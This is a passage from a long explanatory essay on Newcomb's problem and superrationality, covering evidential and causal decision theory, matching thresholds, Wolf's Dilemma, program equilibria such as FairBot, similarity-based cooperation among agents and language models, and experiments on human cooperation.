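Hofstadter's letter also asked his friends to imagine that everyone else had answered a week earlier. It then asked whether they would want to take their own answers back if they learned, after sending them in, that the others were only now deciding. He clearly thought, as Lewis did, that the timing shouldn't matter. So a reader who accepts the argument about the envelopes can't take both boxes merely because the Being has already set them up.

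But the million gets into the box in a different way from the letters in the envelopes. Hofstadter's players all answer the same question, while the Being has to predict what somebody else will do, which he can do in several ways. Suppose a teacher wants to predict what the schoolgirl from Hofstadter's example will write when she divides 507 by 13. The teacher could do the division herself and assume the girl will get it right. She could also study how the girl does division and work out what she will write, mistakes included. If the girl's brother always gets the same marks as she does, the teacher could even look up his answer.

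A Being who works like the first teacher would figure out what reason requires and assume that everyone will do it. If reason requires taking both boxes, he leaves every opaque box empty, and anyone who takes only that box gets nothing. Taking one box therefore wins money only if reason requires it, which is what the chooser was trying to determine. Binmore found the same gap in Hofstadter's argument for cooperating.

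Nozick's Being is closer to the second teacher. He measures people's brains before he predicts, so he should be able to foresee bad reasoning as easily as good reasoning. The chooser can then expect the prediction to match his choice without first knowing which choice is rational, much as he could with a deterministic copy. One-boxing follows most naturally from Hofstadter's way of thinking in this case, because if the chooser's reasoning leads him to take one box, the Being has already foreseen that reasoning and put the million in.

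The third teacher ignores the girl's reasoning. A Being might similarly notice that people born in one town nearly always take one box and people born in another nearly always take both. He could then predict choices from birthplace alone, with excellent accuracy. But a chooser who knew the method and his own birthplace would know what was in the box, so his choice would tell him nothing about it, and EDT would join CDT in recommending both boxes. If the Being used a gene instead, and the chooser didn't know whether he had it, his choice would be evidence about the gene, so EDT would recommend one box. Superrationality wouldn't, because the Being has paid no attention to anyone's reasoning.

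The Being also differs from a fellow player because he has nothing at stake. Sobel argues that some versions of Newcomb's problem, though not all, are prisoner's dilemmas between the chooser and the predictor. Suppose instead that the Being has to pay the million himself, but seeing someone pass up the $1,000 is worth two million to him. He saves a million by leaving the box empty, whatever the chooser does. Still, he would rather fill it for a one-boxer, which leaves him a million ahead, than leave it empty for a two-boxer, which leaves him with nothing. The chooser also prefers the first outcome, since he gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. But the Being is tempted to leave the box empty, just as the chooser is tempted to take both boxes. However well the Being predicts, the chooser can't be sure that he will fill the box for a one-boxer, and has to ask whether the Being is superrational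 too.

Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, connect one-boxing with superrationality in a different way. They think one-boxers and two-boxers are both rational but make different assumptions. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty thinks the prediction was right but would have been wrong if she had taken one box. A one-boxer thinks the prediction would have been right whatever she did. Fourny and colleagues apply the one-boxer's assumption to games where players take turns. They believe this is the equivalent of superrationality for such games, although they describe the link as "not established".

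In one of their examples, Peter can end the game at once, which gives him and Mary 0 each, or trust her. If he trusts her, she can cooperate, which gives them 1 each, or cheat, which gives her 2 and him -1. In the standard analysis, Mary would cheat, so Peter ends the game. If Mary makes the one-boxer's assumption, she thinks Peter would have foreseen her cheating and ended the game, leaving her with 0. She therefore cooperates, he trusts her, and they get 1 each.

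When Mary chooses, she can see that Peter has trusted her, so she is like a chooser in Newcomb's problem who can see the million before deciding whether to take the extra $1,000 as well. Most evidential decision theorists would take both boxes in that situation, since their choice is no longer evidence about the contents. So a person can be a one-boxer in the usual problem and still cheat Peter. Mary's reasoning needs the stronger assumption that Peter's foresight would have held even in a case that she can see hasn't happened.

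### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers like to ask two-boxers why, if they are so clever, they aren't rich. Suppose that a thousand people of each kind face a Being who is right 99 per cent of the time:

| | Found the box full | Found the box empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1,000 one-boxers** | 990 people, $1,000,000 each | 10 people, $0 each | $990,000 |
| **1,000 two-boxers** | 10 people, $1,001,000 each | 990 people, $1,000 each | $11,000 |

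Hofstadter uses the same kind of argument against the friends who defected.

Two-boxers accept that one-boxers do better on average, but think the comparison is unfair. Among the people who found a full box, those who took both did better by $1,000, and the same is true of the people who found an empty one. One-boxers are richer because nearly all of them had a full box, and its contents were settled before they chose. Lewis said that he wasn't rich because "riches were reserved for the irrational", a remark that Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) quote in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*. Two-boxers can also ask why one-boxers aren't even richer, since they could have taken another $1,000.

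The philosopher James Joyce tells this as a conversation between Rachel, who has taken both boxes, and Irene, who has taken one. Rachel asks Irene why she didn't take the extra thousand. Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich. Joyce points out that this doesn't answer the question, since Rachel knows why she isn't rich and was asking about Irene's thousand. But Bourne and Caddick Bourne observe that Irene can borrow Lewis's reply. By her standards, only an irrational person could get the full $1,001,000, so missing out on it doesn't count against her. They conclude that each side can make the other look absurd, but that this doesn't show the other is irrational.

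That may be too generous to both sides, because Lewis's reply is better in some cases than in others. If an eccentric paid a million dollars to everyone who believed that seven times eight is 54, people who were bad at arithmetic would get rich, but nobody would think they were right. The Being, however, pays anyone who leaves the $1,000, whatever their beliefs or reasons, and even a convinced two-boxer could leave it. This makes it harder to say that he rewards irrationality, unless one has already decided that leaving the money is irrational. But it doesn't refute the two-boxer, who can still say that leaving the money has never made anyone richer than taking it would have.

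Elga's play *Newcomb University* restates the same taunt using electric shocks. Professor Causey's outlets pose a Newcomb problem in which keeping his finger out corresponds to taking one box. The visitor, Ms. Neutra, notices that cats, children and first-year students are safe, while the expert keeps getting shocked. In his notes, Elga gives Causey some possible defences. Nearly every time Causey approaches an outlet, he will get a shock whatever he does, so he sensibly chooses the milder one. He might do well to become someone who leaves outlets alone, or to find a job in another building, but a causal decision theorist can agree with that.

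Professor Evidentia, who won't let Neutra tell her what happened the week before, illustrates an awkward consequence of one-boxing under EDT. Suppose an infallible Being offers an evidential decision theorist a free look inside the opaque box before she chooses. If she looked, she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and the Being, foreseeing this, would have left the opaque box empty. Looking is therefore a sign that she will get $1,000 instead of $1,000,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $999,000 not to look. It is strange to pay so much to avoid information that is obviously relevant to her choice.

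Later in the play, it turns out that the device scanned the wrong woman, and Neutra has to decide whether to shock Evidentia. Evidentia tells Neutra that the shock would be rational and kind, but hopes that she won't give it. Evidentia remembers what happened to her last week, and from her point of view the shock can only hurt. Someone who cared about a one-boxer and had seen inside the box would likewise hope that the one-boxer would take both boxes.

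Elga concludes that each side must give a good argument for its answer and also explain why the other answer is so tempting. One-boxers can point out that people rarely meet reliable predictors and are used to closed boxes whose contents have nothing to do with their choices, which may be why two-boxing feels like common sense.

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 39 per cent accepted or leaned towards two-boxing and 31 per cent one-boxing. In the 2009 survey the figures were 31 and 21 per cent, and nearly a quarter of respondents said they didn't know the problem well enough to answer. Gardner's readers had favoured one-boxing by more than two to one.

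### What if the chooser is the prediction?

If the Being makes his prediction by running a detailed simulation of the chooser, the chooser has the same worry as Dr. Evil, because he may be the simulation. The Being has to keep the chooser from finding out which he is. Otherwise the simulated chooser could take one box, and the real chooser, knowing he was real, could take both and leave with $1,001,000. Since neither can tell which he is, the indifference principle gives each possibility a credence of one half.

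The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that this doubt allows people to take one box without believing that their choices affect the past. Suppose that the chooser is a causal decision theorist who wants the real chooser to win as much as possible, whether or not he is that person. If he is the simulation, taking one box causes the Being to put the million in, so the real chooser gets $1,000,000 more than he would have got otherwise. If he is the real chooser, taking one box costs him $1,000. The expected gain from taking one box is

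½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

One-boxing is better as long as the chooser's credence that he is the simulation is above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent.

If the chooser cares only about his own winnings, the argument fails. A simulated chooser can't spend the money, and the Being may switch him off as soon as he has chosen. One-boxing then gains him nothing if he is the simulation and costs him $1,000 if he is real. He loses $500 on average, so CDT still recommends taking both boxes.

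Decision theories usually take people's goals as given, so they don't usually require the simulation to care about the real person, however alike the two are. A man can consistently want money for himself and not for someone else with the same memories. Dr. Evil has no affection for Dup, either. He surrenders under CDT because the PDF has given Dup something to lose. The Being could do the same to the simulation by rewarding it for taking one box. If the reward were worth more than $1,000 to a selfish chooser, he would take one box under CDT.

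Matching reasoning gives a different result for the selfish chooser. If he assumes that the real and simulated choosers will do the same thing, taking one box is worth ½ × $1,000,000 = $500,000 to him and taking both is worth ½ × $1,000 = $500, so he should take one box.

It may seem that a causal decision theorist could also use this kind of doubt to justify cooperating with an exact copy, since neither twin knows which of the two he is. The table shows how much he should expect to gain or lose by taking one box or cooperating, if he gives each possibility a credence of one half and the dilemma has Lewis's payoffs:

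| Problem and goal | If he is the simulation or duplicate | If he is the real chooser or original | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb: the real chooser's winnings | +$1,000,000 | −$1,000 | +$499,500 |
| Newcomb: his own winnings | $0 | −$1,000 | −$500 |
| Twins: his own winnings | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Twins: the original's winnings, whoever he is | +$1,000,000 | −$1,000 | +$499,500 |

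In the usual twin prisoner's dilemma, a player's doubt about which twin he is makes no difference, because cooperating costs a selfish player $1,000 either way. In the last row, both twins want the original to be rich. A player who may be the duplicate then has an excellent causal reason to cooperate, because cooperating may get the original the million. The doubt therefore gives a causal decision theorist a reason to cooperate only when the two copies share a goal that one can achieve for the other. This agrees with Cooper and colleagues' result for copies with a single utility function.

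Suppose one twin wears a blue hat and the other a red hat, and each knows which colour the original wears. Each then knows who he is, but they will probably still choose alike unless hat colour affects how they reason. Anyone who thought cooperating was right without the hats will probably still think so with them, which suggests that uncertainty about identity wasn't the reason.

A Being may also predict accurately without creating anyone the chooser could be. He might have observed thousands of similar people, or know which genes go with one-boxing. A chooser who knew this could be certain that he was real, and a causal decision theorist would then take both boxes even if he cared only about the real chooser's winnings. A chooser who didn't know the Being's method would need only the 0.1 per cent suspicion that he wasn't real to justify taking one box, so the objection is weaker against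 him. But the argument still depends on how the Being makes his predictions, and most one-boxers would take one box without asking about that.

Many one-boxers also find the choice obvious for a reason unrelated to simulations. The computer scientist Gary Drescher imagines a chooser who can practise with play money as often as he likes. The chooser might change his mind at the last second, or decide by whether the next word he thinks of has an even number of letters. He finds the play million every time he takes one box and never when he takes both. When the Being then offers real money, he would find it hard to believe that he could take the extra $1,000 without losing the million.

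A two-boxer can reply that in every practice round, taking both boxes would have earned $1,000 more than taking one. When the comparison was between two groups of a thousand people, he could explain the results by saying that the Being favours a certain kind of person. He can't say that here, because the same person gets both results. He has to say instead that the Being favours a certain state of mind, and that the chooser can't change the state of mind he was in a moment ago.

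The practice rounds would also help the chooser find out what kind of Being he faces. If the Being relied on genes or birthplaces, which don't change between rounds, he would start making mistakes as soon as the chooser began to experiment. A Being who kept up with every whim would have to be following the chooser's thoughts very closely, which is the kind of match Hofstadter's argument needs. Even then, the match matters only when the money is real, and a Being might predict serious decisions very well without being able to guess what someone will do for fun.

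## How alike must two reasoners be, and how could they know it?

An exact copy of a reasoner is certain to make the same choice, and the Being in Newcomb's problem, who anticipates every whim, is almost certain to predict that choice correctly. Most people in a one-shot dilemma know far less about the other player. They have to estimate how likely he is to choose as they do, and the payoffs determine whether that probability is high enough to justify cooperating.

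### The matching threshold

Let q be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice she makes. If she cooperates, she gets R with probability q and S otherwise. If she defects, she gets P with probability q and T otherwise. EDT therefore recommends cooperating if

qR + (1 − q)S > qP + (1 − q)T

Collecting the terms in q gives

q > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P))

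With Hofstadter's payoffs, T − S is 5 and R − P is 2, so the threshold is 5/7. The threshold is above one half in any prisoner's dilemma because T − S is always larger than R − P, but with Lewis's payoffs it is only slightly above one half.

Fischer and Savranevski (2023), in *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation*, derive the same threshold and extend it to other games. There are 78 basic games in which two players have two moves each and rank the four outcomes without ties. In 57 of them, the chance of a match can change at least one player's best choice. In Fourny's version of Chicken, for example, swerving is better if q is above one half.

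Players who have met before can estimate q from their record. If they made the same choice in two of the last three rounds, the estimate is 2/3, which is slightly too low for EDT to recommend cooperating with Hofstadter's payoffs. But two people who have both cooperated a hundred times out of kindness have matched every time, and this is poor evidence about what one of them would do in a round where the other defected. To allow for this, let a be the chance of a match if the agent cooperates and b the chance if she defects. EDT then recommends cooperating if (R − S)a + (T − P)b > T − S. With Hofstadter's payoffs this is 3a + 4b > 5, so b has to be above one half even if a is 1.

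A much weaker match can be enough when a person can benefit many others by giving up a fixed amount. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, changes Hofstadter's game so that each of twenty players either gives every other player $2 or takes $5 for herself. Under EDT, giving is better if it raises the expected number of other givers by more than 2.5, or each other player's chance of giving by about 13 percentage points. With a thousand players, an increase of a quarter of a percentage point would be enough. Oesterheld is interested in civilisations scattered across a vast universe, where he thinks even very weak correlations add up.

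### What breaks a match

Hofstadter meant his sealed envelopes to show that it doesn't matter whether the others have already chosen. This is right as long as everyone reasons the same way about the timing. But if one player knows he is first and the other knows she is second, their situations differ slightly. She may think, as Sidney Nagel did, that everything is already fixed, while he does not. If that thought leads her to defect, her reasoning no longer matches his.

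Knowing what the others have chosen weakens the case for cooperation even more. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a player of his $2 and $5 game takes a postcard marked C to the post office. The postal worker has become an almost perfect predictor of these games, and he tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Her choice is now hardly any evidence about theirs, so EDT no longer gives her a reason to cooperate. She would also defect if he told her that everyone else was cooperating. But he gives all the players such predictions. If 19 of them defect, none gets more than $7, whereas each would have received $38 if all had cooperated.

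Oesterheld sums this up as "lack of knowledge is evidential power". A player who knows less about the others can learn more about them from her own choice. He also thinks she can resist the postal worker by acting on the policy she would have committed herself to before she heard his prediction. Decision theorists call this updatelessness. If all the players had committed themselves to cooperating whatever the postal worker said, his pessimistic prediction would not have come true. But a player who accepts this has to give up $5 even when she is nearly certain that the others are defecting, much as a man who follows FDT has to refuse a blackmailer who is already at the door.

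A player's ignorance about the others can preserve a correlation between their choices, but it can't make that correlation strong. A player who has no idea how many people cooperate still expects a correlation too weak to justify cooperating under Hofstadter's payoffs.

The other player must also share the reason for cooperating. Oesterheld points out that if someone acts only for reason X, his choice is no evidence about people who don't care about X. Charles Brenner, who cooperated to protect his reputation, had no grounds for expecting the same from friends who didn't mind being known as defectors.

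Different goals can remove the reason to cooperate, but they don't always. Each player in a prisoner's dilemma wants money for herself, and this difference doesn't stop them from reasoning alike. It matters more if one of them has a different kind of goal. Suppose a player values each dollar the other gets at 70 cents. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1 to her and defecting is worth 5. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 3.5 and defecting 1.7. She will therefore cooperate whatever the other player does, and a selfish player who knows this has no reason to cooperate with her, however similar their minds are in other ways.

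Finally, a player may try to exploit the similarity between the players. Oesterheld imagines a player, Dennis, who notices that his reasoning determines what everyone will do and decides that the rational policy is to cooperate unless one's name is Dennis. But another player, Dana, can make an exception for herself by the same reasoning, and so can everyone else, so they all defect. Dennis would do no better by training himself to do the opposite of whatever the others do. He would then have to cooperate when they defected, and if they reason as he does, they will have had the same idea. More than two players also can't all be each other's opposites, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing.

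### Wolf's Dilemma and reverberant doubt

In Wolf's Dilemma, pushing a button guarantees a player $100 but ruins everyone else's chance of $1,000. With two players, T and P are both $100, R is $1,000 and S is $0. The matching threshold is 100/(100 + 900), or 10 per cent, so even poorly matched players can expect more from not pushing.

Holding back is much harder with twenty players. If each of the other nineteen pushes independently with probability e, holding back is worth $1,000 × (1 − e)^19 on average, which is less than $100 when e is above 11.4 per cent.

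Hofstadter thought that a much smaller doubt could end with everyone pushing, once the players realised that they shared it. He called this "reverberant doubt" but didn't put numbers on it. To do so, suppose that players are a little unsteady, and that each one's chance of pushing is $100 divided by the sum of $100 and what he thinks holding back is worth. A player who starts out completely confident in the others then goes through these stages:

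| Stage | Chance he thinks each of the others will push | What holding back is worth | His own chance of pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | $1,000 | 9% |
| 2 | 9% | $164 | 38% |
| 3 | 38% | $0.12 | 99.9% |

At each stage he realises that the others have reasoned as far as he has, and uses his own chance of pushing as an estimate of theirs. After three rounds he is almost certain to push, though he has learned nothing new about anyone. With only two players, the same rule settles at a 10 per cent chance of pushing, so the small doubt grows into near-certainty here because the group is larger.

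Hofstadter suspected that sharp logicians would fall into this cascade of doubt faster than "amiable slowpokes". That may be true of clever people who waver, but cleverness alone doesn't start the cascade. If everyone is known to push only when pushing pays more, a 9 per cent doubt gives nobody a reason to push. Holding back is also easier to justify if the other players resemble each other. A player who thinks the other nineteen will either all hold back or all push needs only a 10 per cent chance that they hold back to justify holding back too.

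In a grimmer version, the players are strapped into chairs with revolvers at their heads. Anyone who pushes has a 10 per cent chance of dying. If N people hold back, each of them has a 1 in N² chance of dying. Holding back is therefore safer if at least three others also hold back, and if all twenty do, each person's risk is only 1 in 400. Hofstadter expected many people to push and think they were playing it safe. But pushing is safer only if the others are very unlikely to hold back. Even if each of them had only a one-in-five chance of holding back, someone who held back would have about an 8 per cent chance of dying.

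Hofstadter contrasted two motives, hope for asymmetry in the prisoner's dilemma and fear of it in Wolf's Dilemma. We can measure both from the payoffs. T − R is what a player can hope to gain by defecting against a cooperator, and P − S is what she fears losing by cooperating with a defector. In Wolf's Dilemma for two, T − R is −$900, so she has nothing to hope for, and P − S is $100. But Hofstadter's contrast is too simple, because players have reason for both hope and fear in his prisoner's dilemma, where T − R is 2 points and P − S is 1.

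The distinction still affects what players need to know. In Wolf's Dilemma, a promise that the other player will cooperate is enough, because it removes the fear. The same promise leaves the temptation to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. There a player needs to know that the other will do *whatever she does*, which is much harder to establish.

### Which choices count as the same?

*Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*, an online post, describes two games in which, unlike in the cases so far, it isn't obvious what it means to make the same choice. In the first, two exact copies each call heads or tails, and each gets a point if the calls agree, so they are sure to win. In the second, each gets a point only if the calls differ, so the copies win only half the time even if each has a separate coin to toss.

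But these are the same game with different labels. Swapping the words "heads" and "tails" on one player's buttons turns the first game into the second. The names of the moves make no difference in ordinary game theory, but a superrational player has to care about them, because she expects her copy to press the button with the same word on it. The post accepts the reasoning in both games and concludes that superrationality can't provide the tidy theory of games that some people had hoped for.

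This is a good objection to superrationality as a general theory, but it doesn't affect the prisoner's dilemma. Only one pairing of the moves makes that game symmetric, with cooperating paired with cooperating and defecting with defecting. Relabelling one player's buttons doesn't hide this, since the players can still tell from the payoffs which button is which. In the coin game, heads can be paired with either heads or tails, and the payoffs fit both pairings equally well. The players then need to know something about what makes them alike, such as a shared habit of picking whatever comes first in the alphabet.

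One commenter on the post says that players who can see that they are "player 1" and "player 2" could use their numbers to make different calls. The author answers that players with different numbers might not match in a prisoner's dilemma either. Another commenter suggests that each copy toss a coin several times and read the results as a number, with the larger number deciding who calls heads and who calls tails. After ten tosses, the chance of a tie is 1 in 1,024. This doesn't work for copies so exact that even their coins agree, but slightly different copies could use it and still make the same choice about cooperating, because the argument for cooperating doesn't involve coins.

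A similar problem arises for players who aren't copies. Dennis could describe his choice as "defecting" or as "doing what is best for Dennis", and only the first description fits what Dana does for her own sake. Oesterheld compares this to the difficulty of identifying which principle a person is acting on when applying Kant's test. He thinks there is a right answer about whether two choices match, because it is a question about evidence, but he doesn't expect a simple general method for finding it. Still, near-copies who read the letter in different fonts, or who differ in how well they play basketball, will almost certainly choose alike, because those differences are unlikely to affect their reasoning.

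### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs can sometimes check how alike they are. Howard's MIRROR does this by comparing its opponent's code with its own. Suppose two people each choose a program to play a prisoner's dilemma for them, and each program can read the other before it moves. If both choose MIRROR, the programs cooperate and each person gets 3. If one person switches to a different program, the other's MIRROR will defect, and the person who switched will get at most 1.

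The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium, because neither person could do better by submitting a different program. It is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in the game of choosing programs. This avoids the dispute between CDT and EDT, because the choice of program causally affects what the other program does. A causal decision theorist who would defect against her own twin can therefore submit MIRROR without giving up her decision theory.

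MIRROR is brittle, though. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment to one program's code. The comment is a note for human readers and doesn't change what the program does, but the two programs now defect against each other. Two people who had the same idea but wrote it in slightly different words would also end up with mutual defection.

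A better program would check what its opponent does rather than how the opponent's code is written. It can't simply run that code, because the opponent might be running the program's code too, and neither would finish. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues use mathematical proofs instead in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). A program called FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

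It isn't obvious what happens when FairBot meets itself, since each copy seems to be waiting for the other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) outlines why they cooperate:

1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If there is a proof of P, FairBot will find it and cooperate, so P will be true. This follows from FairBot's code, so it can itself be proved.
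3. Löb's theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.
4. So there is a proof of P. Both copies find it, and both cooperate.

Nobody can exploit FairBot by submitting a program that defects against it. As long as the proof system never proves anything false, there is no proof that such a program cooperates, so FairBot defects too.

The argument doesn't depend on the two programs having the same text, so two FairBots still cooperate if one has an extra comment in its code. FairBot can also cooperate with programs unlike itself. For example, it cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, though a superrational player would exploit that program. FairBot relies on a proof that the other player will cooperate, and similarity is only one possible reason why the other player would. The simplest version of FairBot needs unlimited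 time to search for proofs, so later work on programs with limited resources had to adapt Löb's theorem.

### Players who see only how different they are

People can't read each other's code, and companies are unlikely to publish theirs to help a rival's program. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, ask what is possible with much less information. In their setup, two people each submit a policy. Each policy receives a single number indicating how different the two policies are, then chooses a move.

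In their main example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A policy consists of one threshold. It receives a measure of the difference between the two policies, cooperates if that measure is no greater than its threshold, and defects otherwise. The measure is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy.

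If both people set a threshold of 1, their policies always cooperate. Suppose one of them lowers hers to 0.9 to try to score more. The gap between their thresholds is now 0.1, so each policy receives a number between 0.1 and 1.1. Hers cooperates 80 per cent of the time and the other cooperates 90 per cent of the time. Since defecting always adds 1 point in this game, she gains 0.2 from her extra defections, but she loses 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 from the other policy's defections. Lowering her threshold therefore reduces her score from 3 to 2.9.

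Thresholds of 1 are therefore a Nash equilibrium, but not the only one. If both people set thresholds of zero or less, their policies always defect, and neither person can do better by changing only their own threshold. Noise can also limit how much cooperation is possible. If mutual cooperation gives each person only 2, a lone defector gets 3, and the errors follow a bell curve, the policies cooperate at most half the time in any equilibrium.

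The main theorem is that players who see only one number for how different they are can reach the same outcomes in equilibrium as players who read each other's full code. Any outcome is an equilibrium under some measure of difference if it gives each player at least as much as she could guarantee herself against an opponent trying to hurt her, which is 1 point in the prisoner's dilemma. This holds even if the measure has only two values, "same" and "different".

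This result offers limited reassurance because the measure of similarity can be strange. It might treat two quite different policies as the same and a policy and its own copy as different, and so support an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only two thirds of the time. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for more sensible measures. Among other things, these measures must not rate any policy as more similar to a given policy than that policy's own copy. The two players then get equal payoffs in any equilibrium for which no other equilibrium is better for both. The theorem covers symmetric games in which each move adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, which excludes Hofstadter's version of the dilemma, where defecting adds 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

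These equilibria are also hard to reach by trial and error, because a policy gains nothing by cooperating with similar policies unless the other policy already does so. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated dilemma, and the networks generally ended up defecting in all 26 runs. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against its own copy and against random opponents, 26 of 28 runs led to partial cooperation.

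*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) builds similarity into the definition of equilibrium. All the players start with the same strategy, and one of them considers switching. With probability b, another player makes the same switch, and otherwise that player keeps the original strategy. The original strategy is a b-similarity equilibrium if no player would gain by switching on these terms. When b is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium, and when b is 1, it is the strategy Hofstadter's rule would pick.

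In their prisoner's dilemma, where T, R, P and S are 3, 2, 1 and 0, everyone cooperates in the only such equilibrium if b is above one half. The matching threshold for q with these payoffs is 3/4. The two thresholds are consistent because b and q measure different things. Suppose both players are defecting and b is one half. If one keeps defecting, the other is certain to match her. If she switches to cooperating, he matches her half the time. The average chance of a match across her two choices is 3/4.

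Some games have no b-similarity equilibrium for values of b between 0 and 1. Kundu and colleagues prove that a player in such an equilibrium falls short of the best shared strategy by at most a fraction 1 − b^(n−1) of the difference between her highest and lowest possible payoffs, where n is the number of players. This guarantee gets weaker in larger groups. If b is 0.9, the maximum shortfall is 10 per cent of that difference for two players but 86 per cent for twenty. A causal decision theorist will also defect in the prisoner's dilemma however high b is, so this kind of equilibrium, unlike a program equilibrium, gives her no reason to cooperate. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the concept mainly as a description of how language models behave.

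In both of these models the players are told how similar they are. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to infer their similarity from how others behave, and that treat their own deliberation as evidence about similar partners. In the related theory of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, mutual cooperation between twins counts as an equilibrium if events never contradict the twins' beliefs. This is a weak test, and both of Hofstadter's kinds of society would pass it. Twins who both believe that defecting would be met with defection will always cooperate, so they will never find out whether they were right.

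A measure of similarity is useful only if it concerns the decision being made. The number in Oesterheld and colleagues' model does, because it compares how the two policies will make that decision. In practice we may have only a more general score, such as how often two language models give the same answers on a test of knowledge or morals. Two models that agree on 95 per cent of such a test don't necessarily have a 95 per cent chance of making the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma. Hofstadter and Raymond Smullyan would surely have agreed about nearly every problem in a logic textbook, but they disagreed about whether to cooperate with a clone.

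## Do people and language models reason superrationally?

Psychologists can't give people exact copies to play against, but they can control what people know about the other player's choice. Learning what the other player has done should stop a player who cooperates because her choice is evidence about the other's, but not one who cooperates out of kindness.

### Cooperating only when the other's choice is unknown

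The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported an experiment of this kind in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). Participants played a series of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, each against a different opponent. According to *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks*, the experimenters told them in some games that a random draw had put them in a "bonus group", which let them see the opponent's choice before making their own.

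In a typical game, T, R, P and S were 85, 75, 30 and 25. Nobandegani, Castanheira and colleagues (2019), in *A Resource-Rational Mechanistic Approach to One-shot Non-cooperative Games*, give the rates of cooperation:

| What the player knew | Cooperated |
|---|---|
| The opponent had defected | 3% |
| The opponent had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing | 37% |

This is odd, because someone who would defect whatever the opponent had done should also defect without knowing what the opponent did. The statistician Leonard Savage called this the sure-thing principle. Whatever the participants guessed about their opponents, between 3 and 16 per cent of them should have cooperated when they didn't know the opponent's choice.

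Altruism doesn't explain the pattern. A player who cooperated with a known cooperator gave up 10 points to gain the opponent 50, while one who cooperated with a known defector gave up 5 to gain the opponent 55. A player who didn't know the opponent's choice faced one of these same two trades, so she had no extra reason to cooperate out of kindness. Resentment may explain why so few people cooperated with a known defector, but it doesn't explain why 84 per cent defected against a known cooperator.

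Evidential reasoning fits much better. The matching threshold for these payoffs is 60/105, or about 57 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for Hofstadter's. A player who has no idea how many people cooperate should expect a two-thirds chance of a match, which is too low for Hofstadter's payoffs but enough here. Under EDT, cooperating is worth 2/3 × 75 + 1/3 × 25, or about 58, and defecting is worth 1/3 × 85 + 2/3 × 30, or about 48. Once she knows the opponent's choice, EDT recommends defecting.

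Shafir and Tversky's own explanation was that people facing uncertainty often fail to think through each possibility in turn, and that some engage in "quasi-magical thinking", which means acting as if they held a magical belief that they don't endorse. A participant might know that she can't influence her opponent and still cooperate as if doing so would help make him cooperate.

A superrational player also cooperates without believing that she influences anyone, but she does so because of an argument. The cooperation rates don't show how many participants had anything like Hofstadter's argument in mind, and 63 per cent of the participants defected.

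Later experiments found a weaker effect. *Brainwave Phase Stability* lists seven. On a simple average of their results, 18 per cent of players cooperated when they knew the other player had defected, 23 per cent when they knew the other had cooperated, and 28 per cent when they didn't know. Cooperation was clearly more common when players didn't know than in both of the other conditions in only four of the seven experiments.

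Nobandegani and colleagues have a rival explanation that involves no thoughts about matching. In their model, a player imagines one outcome of cooperating and one of defecting, then picks the option with the better outcome. She doesn't work out the full expected value of each option. She imagines the outcomes separately, so the opponent may cooperate in one and defect in the other. Large differences between the outcomes are more likely to come to mind than small ones.

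With Shafir and Tversky's payoffs, there are four comparisons she might make:

| Imagined result of cooperating | Imagined result of defecting | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 85 | −10 |
| 75 | 30 | +45 |
| 25 | 85 | −60 |
| 25 | 30 | −5 |

Only the second comparison favours cooperating. If the chance of making each comparison is proportional to the size of the difference (a slight simplification of the model), she cooperates with probability 45/120, or 37.5 per cent, almost exactly the rate Shafir and Tversky found. If she knows what the opponent did, she can't make the second comparison, so she defects.

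Hofstadter also wanted players to compare 75 with 30, the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, but the player in this model does so by accident, because she has forgotten to hold the opponent's choice fixed. If the model is right, people who consider more outcomes should cooperate less. Nobandegani and colleagues cite a 2013 study with Hofstadter's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in which people who scored higher on an intelligence test were less likely to cooperate, and other work in which deliberation led to more defection. These findings count against the view that ordinary cooperators have seen something subtle that defectors missed.

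### How many people take one box?

Shafir and Tversky also gave 40 participants a version of Newcomb's problem. They replaced the mysterious Being with a fictitious computer program that relied on an existing database, to discourage the idea that a choice could affect an earlier prediction. Twenty-six participants took one box and 14 took both. Shafir and Tversky saw no good reason to take one box, so they attributed that choice to quasi-magical thinking too.

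*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes this study and reports two newer experiments. In both, participants imagined a game show whose machine predicted whether they would accept $1,000, and had put $1 million in their bank account if it expected them to refuse. Refusing corresponds to taking one box. The results differed enormously:

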